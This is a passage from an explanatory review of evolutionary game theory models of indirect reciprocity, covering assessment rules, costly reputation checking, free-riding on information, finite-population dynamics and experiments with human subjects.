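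Suppose that 95% of people are good and each kind of mistake has a probability of 1%. An observer sees someone refuse a good recipient. A good donor would appear to do so about 2% of the time, through a failed attempt or a misperception, and a bad donor 99% of the time. Since good people are so much more common, the donor is good with probability

(0.0198 × 0.95)/(0.0198 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 28%.

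The ordinary rule would call him good only 1% of the time. If only half the population were good, the probability would fall to 2%.

This benefit of the doubt protects helpers who made a mistake, but also defectors. With b = 3c, Bayesian judgement usually lowers cooperation. The main exception is image scoring, where it stops mistakes from spreading, and all three types can persist together if there are enough discriminators at the start. Under simple standing, whether public or private, the cooperative end state becomes a mixture of discriminators and a few defectors. Under private stern judging, Bayesian observers still consider everyone good half the time, and defectors win as before.

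In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, players sometimes give bad people a good label or help them anyway, but this leniency does not restore full cooperation under the leading eight. Another approach is to replace the two labels with a finer scale, so that one disputed act matters less. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents this as a way to help cooperation when information is private and noisy.

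Morsky and colleagues also let observers misjudge how many people are good. Under private simple standing, optimists judge too many defectors to be good, so discriminators and cooperation decline. Pessimists refuse to help people whom others consider good and so lose their good reputations, and cooperators replace some of the discriminators. The total amount of help hardly changes, unless pessimism is so extreme that discriminators refuse everyone, in which case defectors take over.

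## What if checking a reputation costs something?

So far, discriminators have checked reputations at no cost, but in real life watching, asking and remembering take time and effort. When defectors are rare, a discriminator helps nearly everyone, just as a cooperator does, but also bears the cost of checking. Cooperators therefore replace discriminators, and when too few people check, defectors come back. Neutral drift can have the same effect without any cost, but it can also favor discriminators, whereas a cost always works against them.

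### A small cost for Tit For Tat players

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, added such a cost to the contest between cooperators, defectors and Tit For Tat players. They were mainly interested in finite populations, but Brandt and Sigmund analysed the same payoffs with the replicator equation. Players have fixed partners and make no mistakes, and a Tit For Tat player pays v in every round for using a more complicated strategy. Relative to defectors, the payoffs per round are

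Px = −c + wbz, Py = 0, Pz = −c + wbz + wcy − v.

Only the term −v is new. Tit For Tat players now do better than cooperators only if wcy, the amount they save by refusing defectors, is greater than v. All three types earn the same where

y = v/(cw) and z = c/(bw).

For b = 4, c = 1, w = 0.9 and v = 0.05, this rest point has 5.6% defectors, 27.8% Tit For Tat players and 66.7% cooperators.

Suppose a population starts with 90% Tit For Tat players, 10% cooperators and hardly any defectors. The ratio of Tit For Tat players to cooperators falls at a relative rate of v, so it halves every 14 units of time, and after 63 units Tit For Tat players make up 28% of the population. Defectors then gain on cooperators. Once defectors exceed 5.6%, Tit For Tat players also gain on cooperators, because there are enough defectors for them to refuse.

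This produces cycles that don't last. Brandt and Sigmund show that paths spiral outwards from the rest point. With these numbers, each loop near it takes about 35 units of time and ends about twice as far away as it began. Every population that contains all three types ends with defectors only, unless it starts at the rest point or on a single exceptional path.

The loops widen because Tit For Tat players benefit from one another, so a small increase in their share raises their payoff and leads to a further increase. Mistakes also put Tit For Tat players at a disadvantage to cooperators, but the loops in that case were closed. A feud needs two Tit For Tat players, so feuds hurt the type more as it becomes more common, and this cancels the tendency of the loops to widen. The cost v is the same in every mix, so it does not cancel that tendency.

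Against defectors alone, the cost of checking makes little difference. Tit For Tat players must make up 5.6% of the population to spread, compared with 3.7% without the cost. The cost hurts them mainly when cooperators are present, because cooperators don't bear it.

In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) found the same outcome in endless games with somewhat different payoffs. Without a cost, nearly every population ended as a mixture of Tit For Tat players and cooperators, but with any cost, defectors took over.

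Toupo and colleagues then let one type mutate into another at a steady rate. For each of the six possible one-way mutations, they found combinations of mutation rate and cost at which the population settles into a lasting cycle from defectors to Tit For Tat players to cooperators and back. This can happen even when the mutation turns Tit For Tat players into cooperators, but in that case the starting mix determines whether the population reaches the cycle or ends up all defectors.

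These results concern only three strategies. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2012) covers many more, in repeated games with small complexity costs, and finds that only defection is evolutionarily stable. But a series of mutants that do almost as well as the residents can still lead a population out of full defection.

### What carries over to reputation

The same basic problem arises here, because a discriminator who meets only good people also pays for information he doesn't use. The assessment rule determines how serious the problem is.

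Image scoring does worse than Tit For Tat. If we subtract a cost v per round from the discriminators' payoff in Brandt and Sigmund's model of reputation with mistakes, we get

Pz − Py = (Px − Py)(1 − q + qh) − v.

Where cooperators and defectors have equal payoffs, discriminators now get v less than either. The line of rest points therefore disappears, leaving no equilibrium with all three types. Above the old line, discriminators do worse than cooperators because of both their refusals and the cost of checking. Their share falls until cooperators no longer do better than defectors, and defectors take over from every starting mix of the three types, however small v is.

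Simple standing and stern judging can survive a small cost if people make mistakes. Even without defectors, some players then have bad labels, and it pays to recognise them. Under simple standing with public labels, the formula from the section on assessment rules becomes

Pz − Px = (1 − ε)c(1 − h) − v.

In a population of discriminators, h is 1/(1 + ε), so cooperators cannot invade if the checking cost v is less than cε(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Under stern judging, cooperators also lose their good label when they help a bad recipient, so checking is worth more. The table shows the highest checking cost per round at which a population of discriminators can keep cooperators out, for b = 4 and c = 1.

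| Rule | 5% of attempts to help fail | 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | none | none |
| Simple standing | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Stern judging | 0.22 | 0.049 |

So fewer mistakes make it harder to sustain costly checking. If the cost is too high under simple standing, the dynamics resemble those of Tit For Tat. For example, with ε = 0.05 and v = 0.1, the three types have equal payoffs when the population has 7% defectors and 29% discriminators, and nearby paths spiral away from that mix.

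Under simple standing, a check can save a player at most c, the cost of one act of help. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) finds a similar limit in a game where a group must contribute enough to reach a threshold and players can pay to learn the threshold. This information is never worth more than the cost of cooperating. Under stern judging, a check can be worth more than c because it also protects the player's own label, and so the help he receives later.

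### Who pays for the shared list?

In these calculations, the person who gives up payoff for information also uses it. Public labels add a problem, because somebody has to observe and report what people do, and everyone can use the result. In *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, Suzuki and Kimura (2013) let an observer watch each encounter and decide whether to give up payoff to label the donor and spread the label. A player's own label depends on how he acts as donor and not on whether he reports on others, so of two players who help in the same way, the one who reports less always earns more. Reporting dies out under every assessment rule and for every ratio of b to c, and indirect reciprocity dies out with it.

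Suzuki and Kimura also simulated 200 players with scores from −5 to +5, under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. When reporting was free, players cooperated more as the cost of helping fell and lives became longer. A reporting cost of 1% of the benefit b destroyed cooperation under all three rules. The result was the same when the recipient, instead of an onlooker, reported on the donor.

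One remedy is to give observers a bad reputation if they don't report. Suzuki and Kimura tried this by adding a second observer who watches the first. Cooperation survived only if the second observer's reports were free. Otherwise players left that job to others, and the original problem recurred among the second observers. This is a second-order free-rider problem, best known from research on punishment, where people who help but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Suzuki and Kimura suggest that competition between groups, or networks in which reporters cluster together, might overcome it.

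### Judging people by whether they paid

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) studies this problem using the replicator equation with four types of player. Cooperators and defectors are as before. The other two types are discriminators who use the same public list of good and bad players. Payers, a share z of the population, contribute a fee k per round towards the list, and evaders, a share u, contribute nothing.

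Payers and evaders treat everyone alike, so they have the same labels and receive the same help. Their payoffs differ only by the fee:

Pz − Pu = −k.

Evaders therefore increase relative to payers in every mix of strategies, for any fee above zero. Once no payers are left, nobody maintains the list, and discriminators can no longer tell whom to refuse.

Sasaki and colleagues' solution is to collect the fee automatically before each round of the donation game. Players who pay are labelled "nice" and the rest "nasty", and discriminators of both kinds help only recipients who are good and nice. Refusing a nasty recipient doesn't harm the donor's label. The idea comes from research on pool punishment, in which people pay in advance into a fund for punishing offenders, so it is clear who hasn't paid.

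Cooperators, defectors and evaders are now all nasty, and only cooperators help them. The table shows the payoffs per round with and without this rule, using simple standing with b = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.05 and k = 0.05.

| Type | Share | Payoff if only helping counts | Payoff if paying counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 10% | 2.34 | −0.57 |
| Defector | 10% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Evading discriminator | 20% | 2.46 | −0.17 |
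| Paying discriminator | 60% | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Evaders go from the highest payoff to less than defectors earn. They still help payers, but payers no longer help them.

A population of payers can resist all three other types if

k < (1 − ε)(b − c)/(1 + ε).

The right-hand side is what a payer gains in each round from exchanging help with other payers, after allowing for mistakes. The condition is the same under simple standing and stern judging. With the numbers above, the fee can be as high as 2.71, almost the entire surplus from an act of help. Payers must still be common enough to recover the fee from one another. In Sasaki and colleagues' example, b is only 1.5c, the fee is 0.3c and 1% of attempts to help fail. Payers then take over from 61.5% of possible starting mixes.

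Payers need surprisingly few members when the fee is low. Against defectors alone, they spread if their share exceeds

z = k/[(1 − ε)(b − c) − εk],

or 1.8% for b = 4, c = 1 and k = 0.05, whereas the threshold under ordinary simple standing is 26%. The fee identifies defectors before they have refused anybody, so payers never waste help on them. This depends on the assumption that no defector pays the fee in order to look nice. The equations also assume that the list works however few people pay for it, although a handful of payers could hardly fund a list for a large population. The true threshold is probably higher.

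Suzuki and Kimura's second observers failed because judging the first observers lowered their payoff. In Sasaki and colleagues' model, the system that collects the fee also records who paid, at no further charge. They assume this record is perfect, but report that occasional errors don't change the main result.

The remaining weakness is a discriminator who pays the fee but also helps people who evade it, as long as they have treated others well. When everyone pays, he does exactly as well as the stricter payers, so his type can spread by drift and let evaders back in. Sasaki and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that errors can prevent this, because errors leave some nasty players whom it is better to refuse.

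### Paying monitors to watch

Instead of sharing the work of checking reputations, a community can pay specialists to do it. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, argue that monitors who charge their users a fee can overcome free-riding on information.

Payment tempts the monitor to invent records instead of observing. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, the cost of observing rises ever more steeply with the share of encounters a monitor watches, and becomes infinite if he watches them all. When he hasn't watched an encounter, he invents a record at no cost. If 90% of players are good, he calls the player good with probability 90%, whatever the player did. Invented records therefore look normal overall but give no information about the individual, so the fee supports cooperation only if the monitor has a reason to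 observe.

### A mixture that keeps its defectors

Checking reputations brings no benefit when there are no defectors to refuse help to, so a cost should do less harm in a population that always contains defectors. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* describes such a population, in which reciprocators who combine gratitude with reputation coexist with defectors when there is no cost. The preprint also adds a fixed cost d that reciprocators incur for keeping track of both the help they received and other people's labels.

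Let s = 1 − (1 − z)^(N − 1) be the probability that a player in a group of N has at least one reciprocator among his partners. The preprint's payoff formula then becomes

Pz − Py = s[(b − 2c) − (b − c)s] − d.

When d is zero, reciprocators can spread from any share, however small. If checking has a cost, they must first reach a threshold share, and they settle at a lower share. The values below are for b = 4 and c = 1.

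| Cost d | Threshold in pairs | Final share in pairs | Threshold in groups of five | Final share in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 67% | none | 24% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 64% | 0.7% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 54% | 3.2% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 44% | 6.3% | 13% |

If d exceeds (b − 2c)²/[4(b − c)], here one third, only defectors survive. This limit is the same for every group size.

Despite the preprint's title, unconditional cooperators die out. Only players who behave like reciprocators get a good label, so cooperators receive no more help than defectors and still pay for helping. Other conditional types also have bad labels. If checking were free, they could at best match defectors by never helping, and could then spread by drift, but a cost makes them do strictly worse than defectors. The preprint therefore argues that a small cost makes the mixture more secure. It does protect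 the mixture against new conditional types, but it also makes all-defection stable, so a population that loses too many reciprocators can no longer recover.

The preprint also assumes a labelling system that makes no errors and has no cost. Its reciprocators bear a cost for using information but not for producing it, so the model doesn't include the free-riding that Suzuki and Kimura described.

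## What changes when the population is finite?

The replicator equation treats each type's share of the population as a continuous quantity, but in a village of 50 people every type has a whole number of members. Chance then matters, and the equation leaves it out. A lone discriminator among 49 defectors may happen to attract a few imitators and end up taking over. Models of finite populations therefore use the probability of each single change, and the replicator equation describes how they behave when the population becomes very large.

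### How one player replaces another

A standard model of a finite population is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran devised for genes. In each step, one player is drawn to reproduce, with a probability proportional to their fitness. Their single offspring has the same type and replaces a player drawn at random, so the population size stays constant. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) added mutation, so that an offspring occasionally plays a different strategy from its parent.

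The Moran process suits genes better than habits, because the odds of reproducing depend on the payoffs of the whole population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a rule that needs only two players' payoffs, now known as pairwise comparison. In each step, a random player compares his payoff with that of another random player and copies the other's type with probability

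1/2 + (β/2)(other's payoff − own payoff)/M.

Here M is the largest possible payoff difference, and β, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. If β is near 0, the player copies the other with a probability close to 1/2. Unlike the imitators in the derivation at the start of this report, he sometimes copies a player who earns less.

### From single steps to the replicator equation

Take N players of two types, A and B, with a share x of type A. The number of A players rises by one if a B player looks at an A player, which has probability x(1 − x), and then copies him. It falls by one if an A player looks at a B player, which is equally likely, and copies him. The two probabilities are

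T⁺ = x(1 − x)[1/2 + (β/2)(Pa − Pb)/M]

T⁻ = x(1 − x)[1/2 − (β/2)(Pa − Pb)/M],

and the average change per step is their difference, (β/M)·x(1 − x)(Pa − Pb). One step changes the share by 1/N, so if N steps count as one unit of time, the average rate of change is

dx/dt = (β/M)·x(1 − x)(Pa − Pb) = (β/M)·x(Pa − P̄).

This is the replicator equation, with a constant that only sets the speed.

The same probabilities also determine the size of the random fluctuations. In each step, the share moves up or down by 1/N with total probability T⁺ + T⁻ = x(1 − x). The variances of successive steps add up to about x(1 − x)/N over one unit of time, so the typical random deviation is √(x(1 − x)/N), which shrinks like 1/√N. If half the players are type A, it is 5 percentage points in a population of 100 and half a point in a population of 10,000. Traulsen and colleagues also simulated cooperators and defectors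 directly and found that the average outcome approaches the replicator equation's prediction as N grows.

The Moran process gives the replicator equation with its right-hand side divided by a positive number that depends on the average payoff. Each population therefore follows the same path at a different speed. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the calculation to any number of types and to mutation, and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) confirms that the change of speed does not affect the rest points or their local stability.

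Chance matters most where selection gives no direction, as on the edge between cooperators and discriminators or on closed loops. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) studied rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one of the others and loses to the third. If a win adds as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts, the replicator equation gives closed loops, but in any finite population chance carries the mix outwards on average. Even if a loss subtracts only half as much as a win adds, so that the replicator equation leads to an even mixture, chance outweighs that pull in Moran populations of fewer than 170 players at β = 0.5. So the loops found earlier, for discriminators who distrust strangers and for Tit For Tat players who make mistakes, can't last in a finite population, even without shocks from outside.

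A finite population without mutation must eventually lose one of its types, but Traulsen and Hauert report that if selection favours coexistence, the average time to that loss grows exponentially with population size. For a large population, the prediction of a stable mixture is therefore correct for practical purposes.

*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) treats the replicator equation as a description of the most probable state of a finite-population process. It cautions that the finite process that matches the equation may need more complex interactions between players than the equation assumes.

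### The chance that one player's type takes over

Without mutation, a finite population always ends with a single type. Theorists call this fixation, and the chance that it happens from one initial player is the fixation probability. To calculate it, let φᵢ be the chance that type A takes over when it has i players, with φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1. The chance must be the same on average after the next step as before it, which means that

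T⁺(φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ) = T⁻(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance by γᵢ = T⁻/T⁺ times as much as the previous one did. The first player raises it from 0 to φ₁, the next adds γ₁φ₁, the one after that γ₁γ₂φ₁, and so on. All these increases add up to 1, so

φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁).

If two types earn the same, every γ is 1 and φ₁ is 1/N. Cooperators and discriminators earn the same when nobody makes mistakes and checking is free, so a single cooperator who appears among discriminators replaces them all with probability 1/N. That is 10% in a group of ten and 0.1% in a group of 1,000.

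When types have different payoffs, the arithmetic is easiest under a variant of pairwise comparison that Traulsen (2006) borrowed from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. A player copies another who earns d more than he does with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β can be any positive number. With β = 1, the probability is 73% if the other player earns 1 more and 27% if he earns 1 less. Under this rule, the ratio γᵢ is e^(−β(Pa − Pb)).

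The following payoffs extend Nowak's two-player table to all three types. Each player acts once as donor and once as recipient, with b = 4 and c = 1, and discriminators recognise a defector with probability q = 0.9.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Defector | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Discriminator | 3 | −0.1 | 3 |

The table assumes that discriminators keep their good labels when they refuse defectors, so it leaves out the main weakness of image scoring. With w in place of q, it is also the table for Tit For Tat, averaged over all rounds.

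A single discriminator among four defectors meets only defectors and earns −0.1, while each defector meets him a quarter of the time and earns 0.1. The calculation below covers every possible number of discriminators, with β = 1.

| Discriminators | Their payoff | Defectors' payoff | γ | Product of the γ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
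| 3 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The lone discriminator takes over with probability 1/(1 + 1.22 + 0.76 + 0.24 + 0.04) = 31%, compared with 20% for a type that earns the same as the residents. He starts at a disadvantage but gains the advantage once one resident imitates him.

In a larger population, more discriminators are needed before selection favours them. According to the replicator equation, discriminators with these payoffs spread if their share exceeds 1/27, or 3.7%. In a finite population of N players, their number must exceed N/27 + 1.1. The extra 1.1 arises because nobody meets himself, so each discriminator has one fewer discriminator to meet than a defector does. The table compares this case with one in which discriminators recognise only half the defectors, where their number must exceed N/3 + 2.

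| Players | Chance for a neutral type | Lone discriminator, q = 0.5 | Lone discriminator, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.045% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0005% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically none | 0.3% |

With 50 players and q = 0.9, three discriminators earn slightly more than defectors, and the first one is copied almost as readily as a neutral type would be. With q = 0.5, the number of discriminators would have to rise to 19 by chance while selection works against them. Very large populations have the same barrier even at q = 0.9. Among 10,000 players, a lone discriminator succeeds about once in 18 billion attempts, which agrees with the replicator equation's prediction that defectors are stable.

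The strength of selection, β, matters as much as the size of the population. A lone cooperator among nine defectors always earns less than they do, yet cooperation takes over with probability 4.8% if β is 0.1 and about two in a million if β is 1.

Traulsen and Hauert explain a simple rule for selection so weak that βN is well below 1. In a reasonably large population and a bistable contest, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral type if the replicator equation's threshold for its type is below one third. On average, an invading type has a third of its interactions with its own kind during a takeover, so it must earn more than the residents at that share. For b = 4c and the payoffs above, this requires q to be greater than one half. Once discriminators are established, they need q to be greater than only c/b, which is one quarter here.

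### Jumps between pure populations

A finite population with mutation never settles permanently. If mutants are rare enough, each mutant's type either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, so the population moves from one pure state to another. Traulsen and Hauert give the condition that the mutation rate must be much smaller than 1/N², which is one in 2,500 for a population of 50. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation processes with small mutations*, proved that the population then spends almost all its time in pure states. The share of time it spends in each can be calculated from the probabilities that a single mutant takes over from each kind of resident.

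For 50 players, with q = 0.9 and β = 1, these probabilities are as follows.

| Residents | Mutant | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Discriminator | 10.5% |
| Defectors | Cooperator | practically none |
| Discriminators | Cooperator | 2% |
| Discriminators | Defector | practically none |
| Cooperators | Defector | 66% |
| Cooperators | Discriminator | 2% |

The population therefore cycles from defectors to discriminators to cooperators and back to defectors. Defectors last for 19 mutants on average and discriminators for 100, since half the mutants are of the type that can replace them. Cooperators last for only three, since either type of mutant can replace them.

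In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and this determines the share of time it spends in each. Let C, D and Z be the shares of time it spends as all cooperators, all defectors and all discriminators. The balance for cooperators is 0.02Z = 0.68C, and for defectors it is 0.66C = 0.105D. Together with C + D + Z = 1, these equations give 82% of the time for discriminators, 15% for defectors and 2% for cooperators.

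Discriminators do so well because a population of them can be replaced only by neutral drift, which is slow. Traulsen and Hauert describe the same effect in group games that players may decline to join, where some contributors also punish defectors. With strong selection, a population of N players spends (N + 2)/(N + 8) of its time with everyone punishing, or about 90% for 50 players. The share is this high because only contributors who don't punish can replace punishers, and they do so by drift.

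How often discriminators prevail depends on the information they have and on how common each type of mutant is. If they recognise only half the defectors, a population of 50 consists of discriminators 2% of the time and defectors 98% of the time. If q is 0.9 but half of all mutants are cooperators and a quarter are of each other type, the figure for discriminators falls from 82% to 70%. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* therefore proposes principles for choosing which strategies to include in a model, one of which is that the set should be unbiased.

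When mutants are common, several types are present at once and the jumps no longer describe what happens. For weak selection, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, found one condition for a type to be more common than average at low mutation rates and another at high rates. A weighted sum of the two gives the condition at any rate in between. At very high rates all types are almost equally common, so a type's payoff in an even mix determines whether it is more common than average. In the table above, this payoff is 1.97 for discriminators, 1.67 for cooperators and 1.47 for defectors. If q is 0.5, defectors earn the most.

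### Why a costly strategy can persist

Under the replicator equation, nearly every mixture of defectors, cooperators and Tit For Tat players evolves to all-defection when checking has a cost. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak chose this contest in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* because all-defection is also its only strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who deviates does worse. In their finite populations with mutation, however, the three types replace one another in the same order as in the example above. Under some conditions, the population spends almost all of its time playing Tit For Tat.

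This can happen in the example if q = 0.9 is read as w, the probability of another round with the same partner, and the Tit For Tat players' payoff is reduced by 0.05 per round. In a population of 50, a cooperator's chance of replacing Tit For Tat players then rises from 2% to 5.3%, and a Tit For Tat player's chance of replacing defectors falls from 10.5% to 8.4%. Tit For Tat players still make up the whole population 58% of the time. The table shows this share for other population sizes, again with rare mutants and β = 1.

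| Players | Tit For Tat, no cost | Defectors, no cost | Tit For Tat, cost 0.05 | Defectors, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 25% | 60% | 31% |
| 50 | 82% | 15% | 58% | 37% |
| 100 | 86% | 13% | 46% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 24% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically none | practically all | practically none | practically all |

When playing Tit For Tat has no cost, a larger population at first helps the strategy, because cooperators need longer to replace it by drift. As the population grows further, the barrier that protects defectors becomes too high for a single mutant to cross. When playing Tit For Tat has a cost, selection favours cooperators over Tit For Tat players, and the cooperators' chance of taking over stays near 5% however large the population is, while the chance of escaping from defection keeps falling. The replicator equation's pessimistic prediction is therefore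 right for large populations with rare mutants, and wrong for groups of a few dozen.

More frequent mutation can change this, as in the models of Toupo and colleagues and of Tkadlec and colleagues. A steady supply of new reciprocators can raise their share above a threshold that a single mutant can hardly cross.

### The simulations of 1998

The first simulations of image scoring showed such cycles. Nowak and Sigmund began with 100 players, each with a randomly chosen threshold k, the lowest recipient score at which the player would help. In every generation they drew 125 pairs of donor and recipient, so a player took part in 2.5 encounters on average. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the donor. Players had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring began with a score of 0.

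In one run, the helpful thresholds −4, −1 and 0 dominated after 20 generations. After 166 generations, only k = 0, the strictest type that still helps strangers, was left. There was no mutation, so the population could not change after that.

Nowak and Sigmund then raised the number of pairs to 300 and let one offspring in a thousand pick a random threshold. Over ten million generations, the population kept cycling. Populations with thresholds of 0 or −1 cooperated for long periods, until drift replaced them with players at −4 or −5, who help almost everybody. Defectors exploited these players and took over, and were later displaced by strict discriminators. When Nowak and Sigmund left out unconditional cooperators, cooperation lasted much longer. The reason is the same as in the rare-mutation example, where defectors have practically no chance of replacing discriminators directly.

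Some simulated players also looked at their own score. One kind helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still low, because a player with a good reputation has less need to improve it. In groups of 20, donors helped in 55% of encounters when everyone knew every score and in 57% when only onlookers did. Another kind helped if either condition held, and the figures rose to 70% and 80%, respectively. Helping was then so common that defectors became the most frequent single strategy. When players considered only their own scores, they helped less than 0.1% of the time, because nobody rewarded a good reputation.

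In the earlier comparison of group sizes, about ten onlookers saw each act. A larger population slows drift, which should protect discriminators, but it also means each player knows less about the others, and this second effect proved stronger. The two-type formula for the threshold, c(2 − w)/(bwq), shows by how much. Players had 20 encounters on average, which corresponds to w = 0.95, and the recipient and the onlookers together were 11 of the donor's N − 1 fellow players.

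| Players | Share who learn of an act (q) | Threshold for discriminators | Helpful strategies in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 19% | 90% |
| 50 | 22% | 49% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 99% | 18% |

The comparison is rough, because simulated players built up scores from several acts, but the formula predicts the collapse at about the right population size. At 100 players, q is barely larger than c/b, which is 10%. A community that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as many witnesses to each act, or gossip that reaches as many people.

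Leimar and Hammerstein doubted that we can learn much about real societies from these simulations. Lecture slides from ICTS (2025), a research centre in Bengaluru, reproduce the abstract of their 2001 paper. They simulated an island model, in which a population consists of many separate groups, to find out how much image scoring depends on chance. Image scoring persisted only if drift was very strong or the cost of helping was very small, and otherwise selection eliminated it. The cost in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations was a tenth of the benefit. Leimar and Hammerstein's alternative, Sugden's standing rule, can be evolutionarily stable, and it usually beats image scoring even when it isn't stable.

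### Which rules suit small communities?

Drift also affects which assessment rules best support cooperation. In 2016, Fernando Santos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco compared second-order rules in finite populations with public labels. They found that the best rules depend on community size, and that only stern judging consistently produces the most cooperation in small communities.

One likely reason is that cooperators are penalized more heavily under stern judging. With the earlier values (ε = 0.05, b = 4 and c = 1), they earn at least 0.217 less per round than discriminators, compared with 0.045 less under simple standing. In a group of ten with β = 1, a lone cooperator has an 8% chance of replacing the discriminators under simple standing, only slightly below the 10% chance under pure drift. Under stern judging, the chance is at most 3%. In a group of 50, the chance is only 0.5%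 even under simple standing, so the difference between the rules matters less as the group grows.

In 2018, Santos, Santos and Pacheco went on to ask whether communities gain from more complicated rules that also consider players' past labels. The rules that produced the most cooperation led players to help in more than 90% of encounters, and the simplest of these rules ignored past labels. Its advantage was clearest when complexity reduced players' payoffs.

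## Do real people behave like the three types?

The models assume that people use strategies like those of cooperators, defectors and discriminators, and that successful strategies spread because people copy whoever earns more. Experimenters have mostly tested these two assumptions in separate games, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Do donors reward a good reputation?

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports the first experimental test, with eight groups of ten Swiss students. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. The students played under pseudonyms for six rounds, each acting once as donor and once as recipient per round. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions, then chose whether to give up 2 francs so that the recipient gained 4. In seven of the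 eight groups, the recipients who got money had better scores on average than those who got none. Students who rarely gave money gave only to recipients with very high scores.

In this game, a donor who helps a good recipient also improves his own score, so we can't tell whether he is rewarding the recipient or trying to raise that score. *Social Status and Group Norms* (Seinen and Schram, 2006) reports an experiment with the same difficulty. Many donors responded to the recipient's last six decisions, but a substantial share also paid attention to their own record.

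Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives. In their experiment, 80 students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. Donors could see a player's last five decisions during only one half of the session, so in the other half that player gained nothing by looking generous. The table shows how often donors helped.

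| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record visible | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record hidden | 37% | 32% |

In all five groups, donors whose own records were hidden helped recipients with better records more often. Some people therefore discriminate even when it doesn't benefit them. But donors helped about twice as often when others could see their record, so much of the help was meant to build a reputation. Donors also treated recipients with hidden records almost as well as those with visible ones, which fits the models' assumption that discriminators help strangers.

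Milinski reports similar behaviour when the reputation people earn in one game affects how others treat them in another. In one experiment, groups of six alternated between a helping game and a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pool that benefits everyone. Players who had not paid into the pool received less help, and contributions stayed high. When players learned that no more helping rounds would follow, contributions fell sharply.

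### How many people are there of each type?

Seinen and Schram classified 36% of their players as altruists and 11% as egoists. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in a working-paper version of their study, found that only four of 80 players always helped and one never did. About half helped more often when the recipient had a better record. The results differ partly because Engelmann and Fischbacher observed each player both when others could see the player's record and when it was hidden. Twenty players helped only when their record was visible. In an experiment where all records are visible, some of these people might have been classified as cooperators.

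In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) asked 168 people, nearly all students, for their strategies directly. The participants played in groups of 12 for 11 rounds and never met the same partner twice. The benefit was 25 units of experimental money, and the cost was 5 in half the groups and 10 in the others. From round 3, players learned what their partner had done in the previous round and what that partner's partner had done in the round before. In rounds 5 and 11, each player stated what they would do for each of the four possible records. The table gives the answers from round 11.

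| Strategy | Cost 5 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 27% | 30% |
| Help only those who helped last time | 25% | 30% |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 13% | 6% |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 15% | 7% |
| Help nobody | 7% | 14% |
| Other strategies | 12% | 13% |

The three types of the basic model (cooperators, defectors, and discriminators who look only at the last action) make up two thirds of the players. All three are common enough to matter, and defectors are the rarest.

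### Do people ask why someone refused?

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people use image scoring or simple standing, which excuses refusing a bad recipient. Each of their 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse everybody. Both rules imply that the others should refuse this player, but only image scoring implies that doing so should make them less likely to receive help later.

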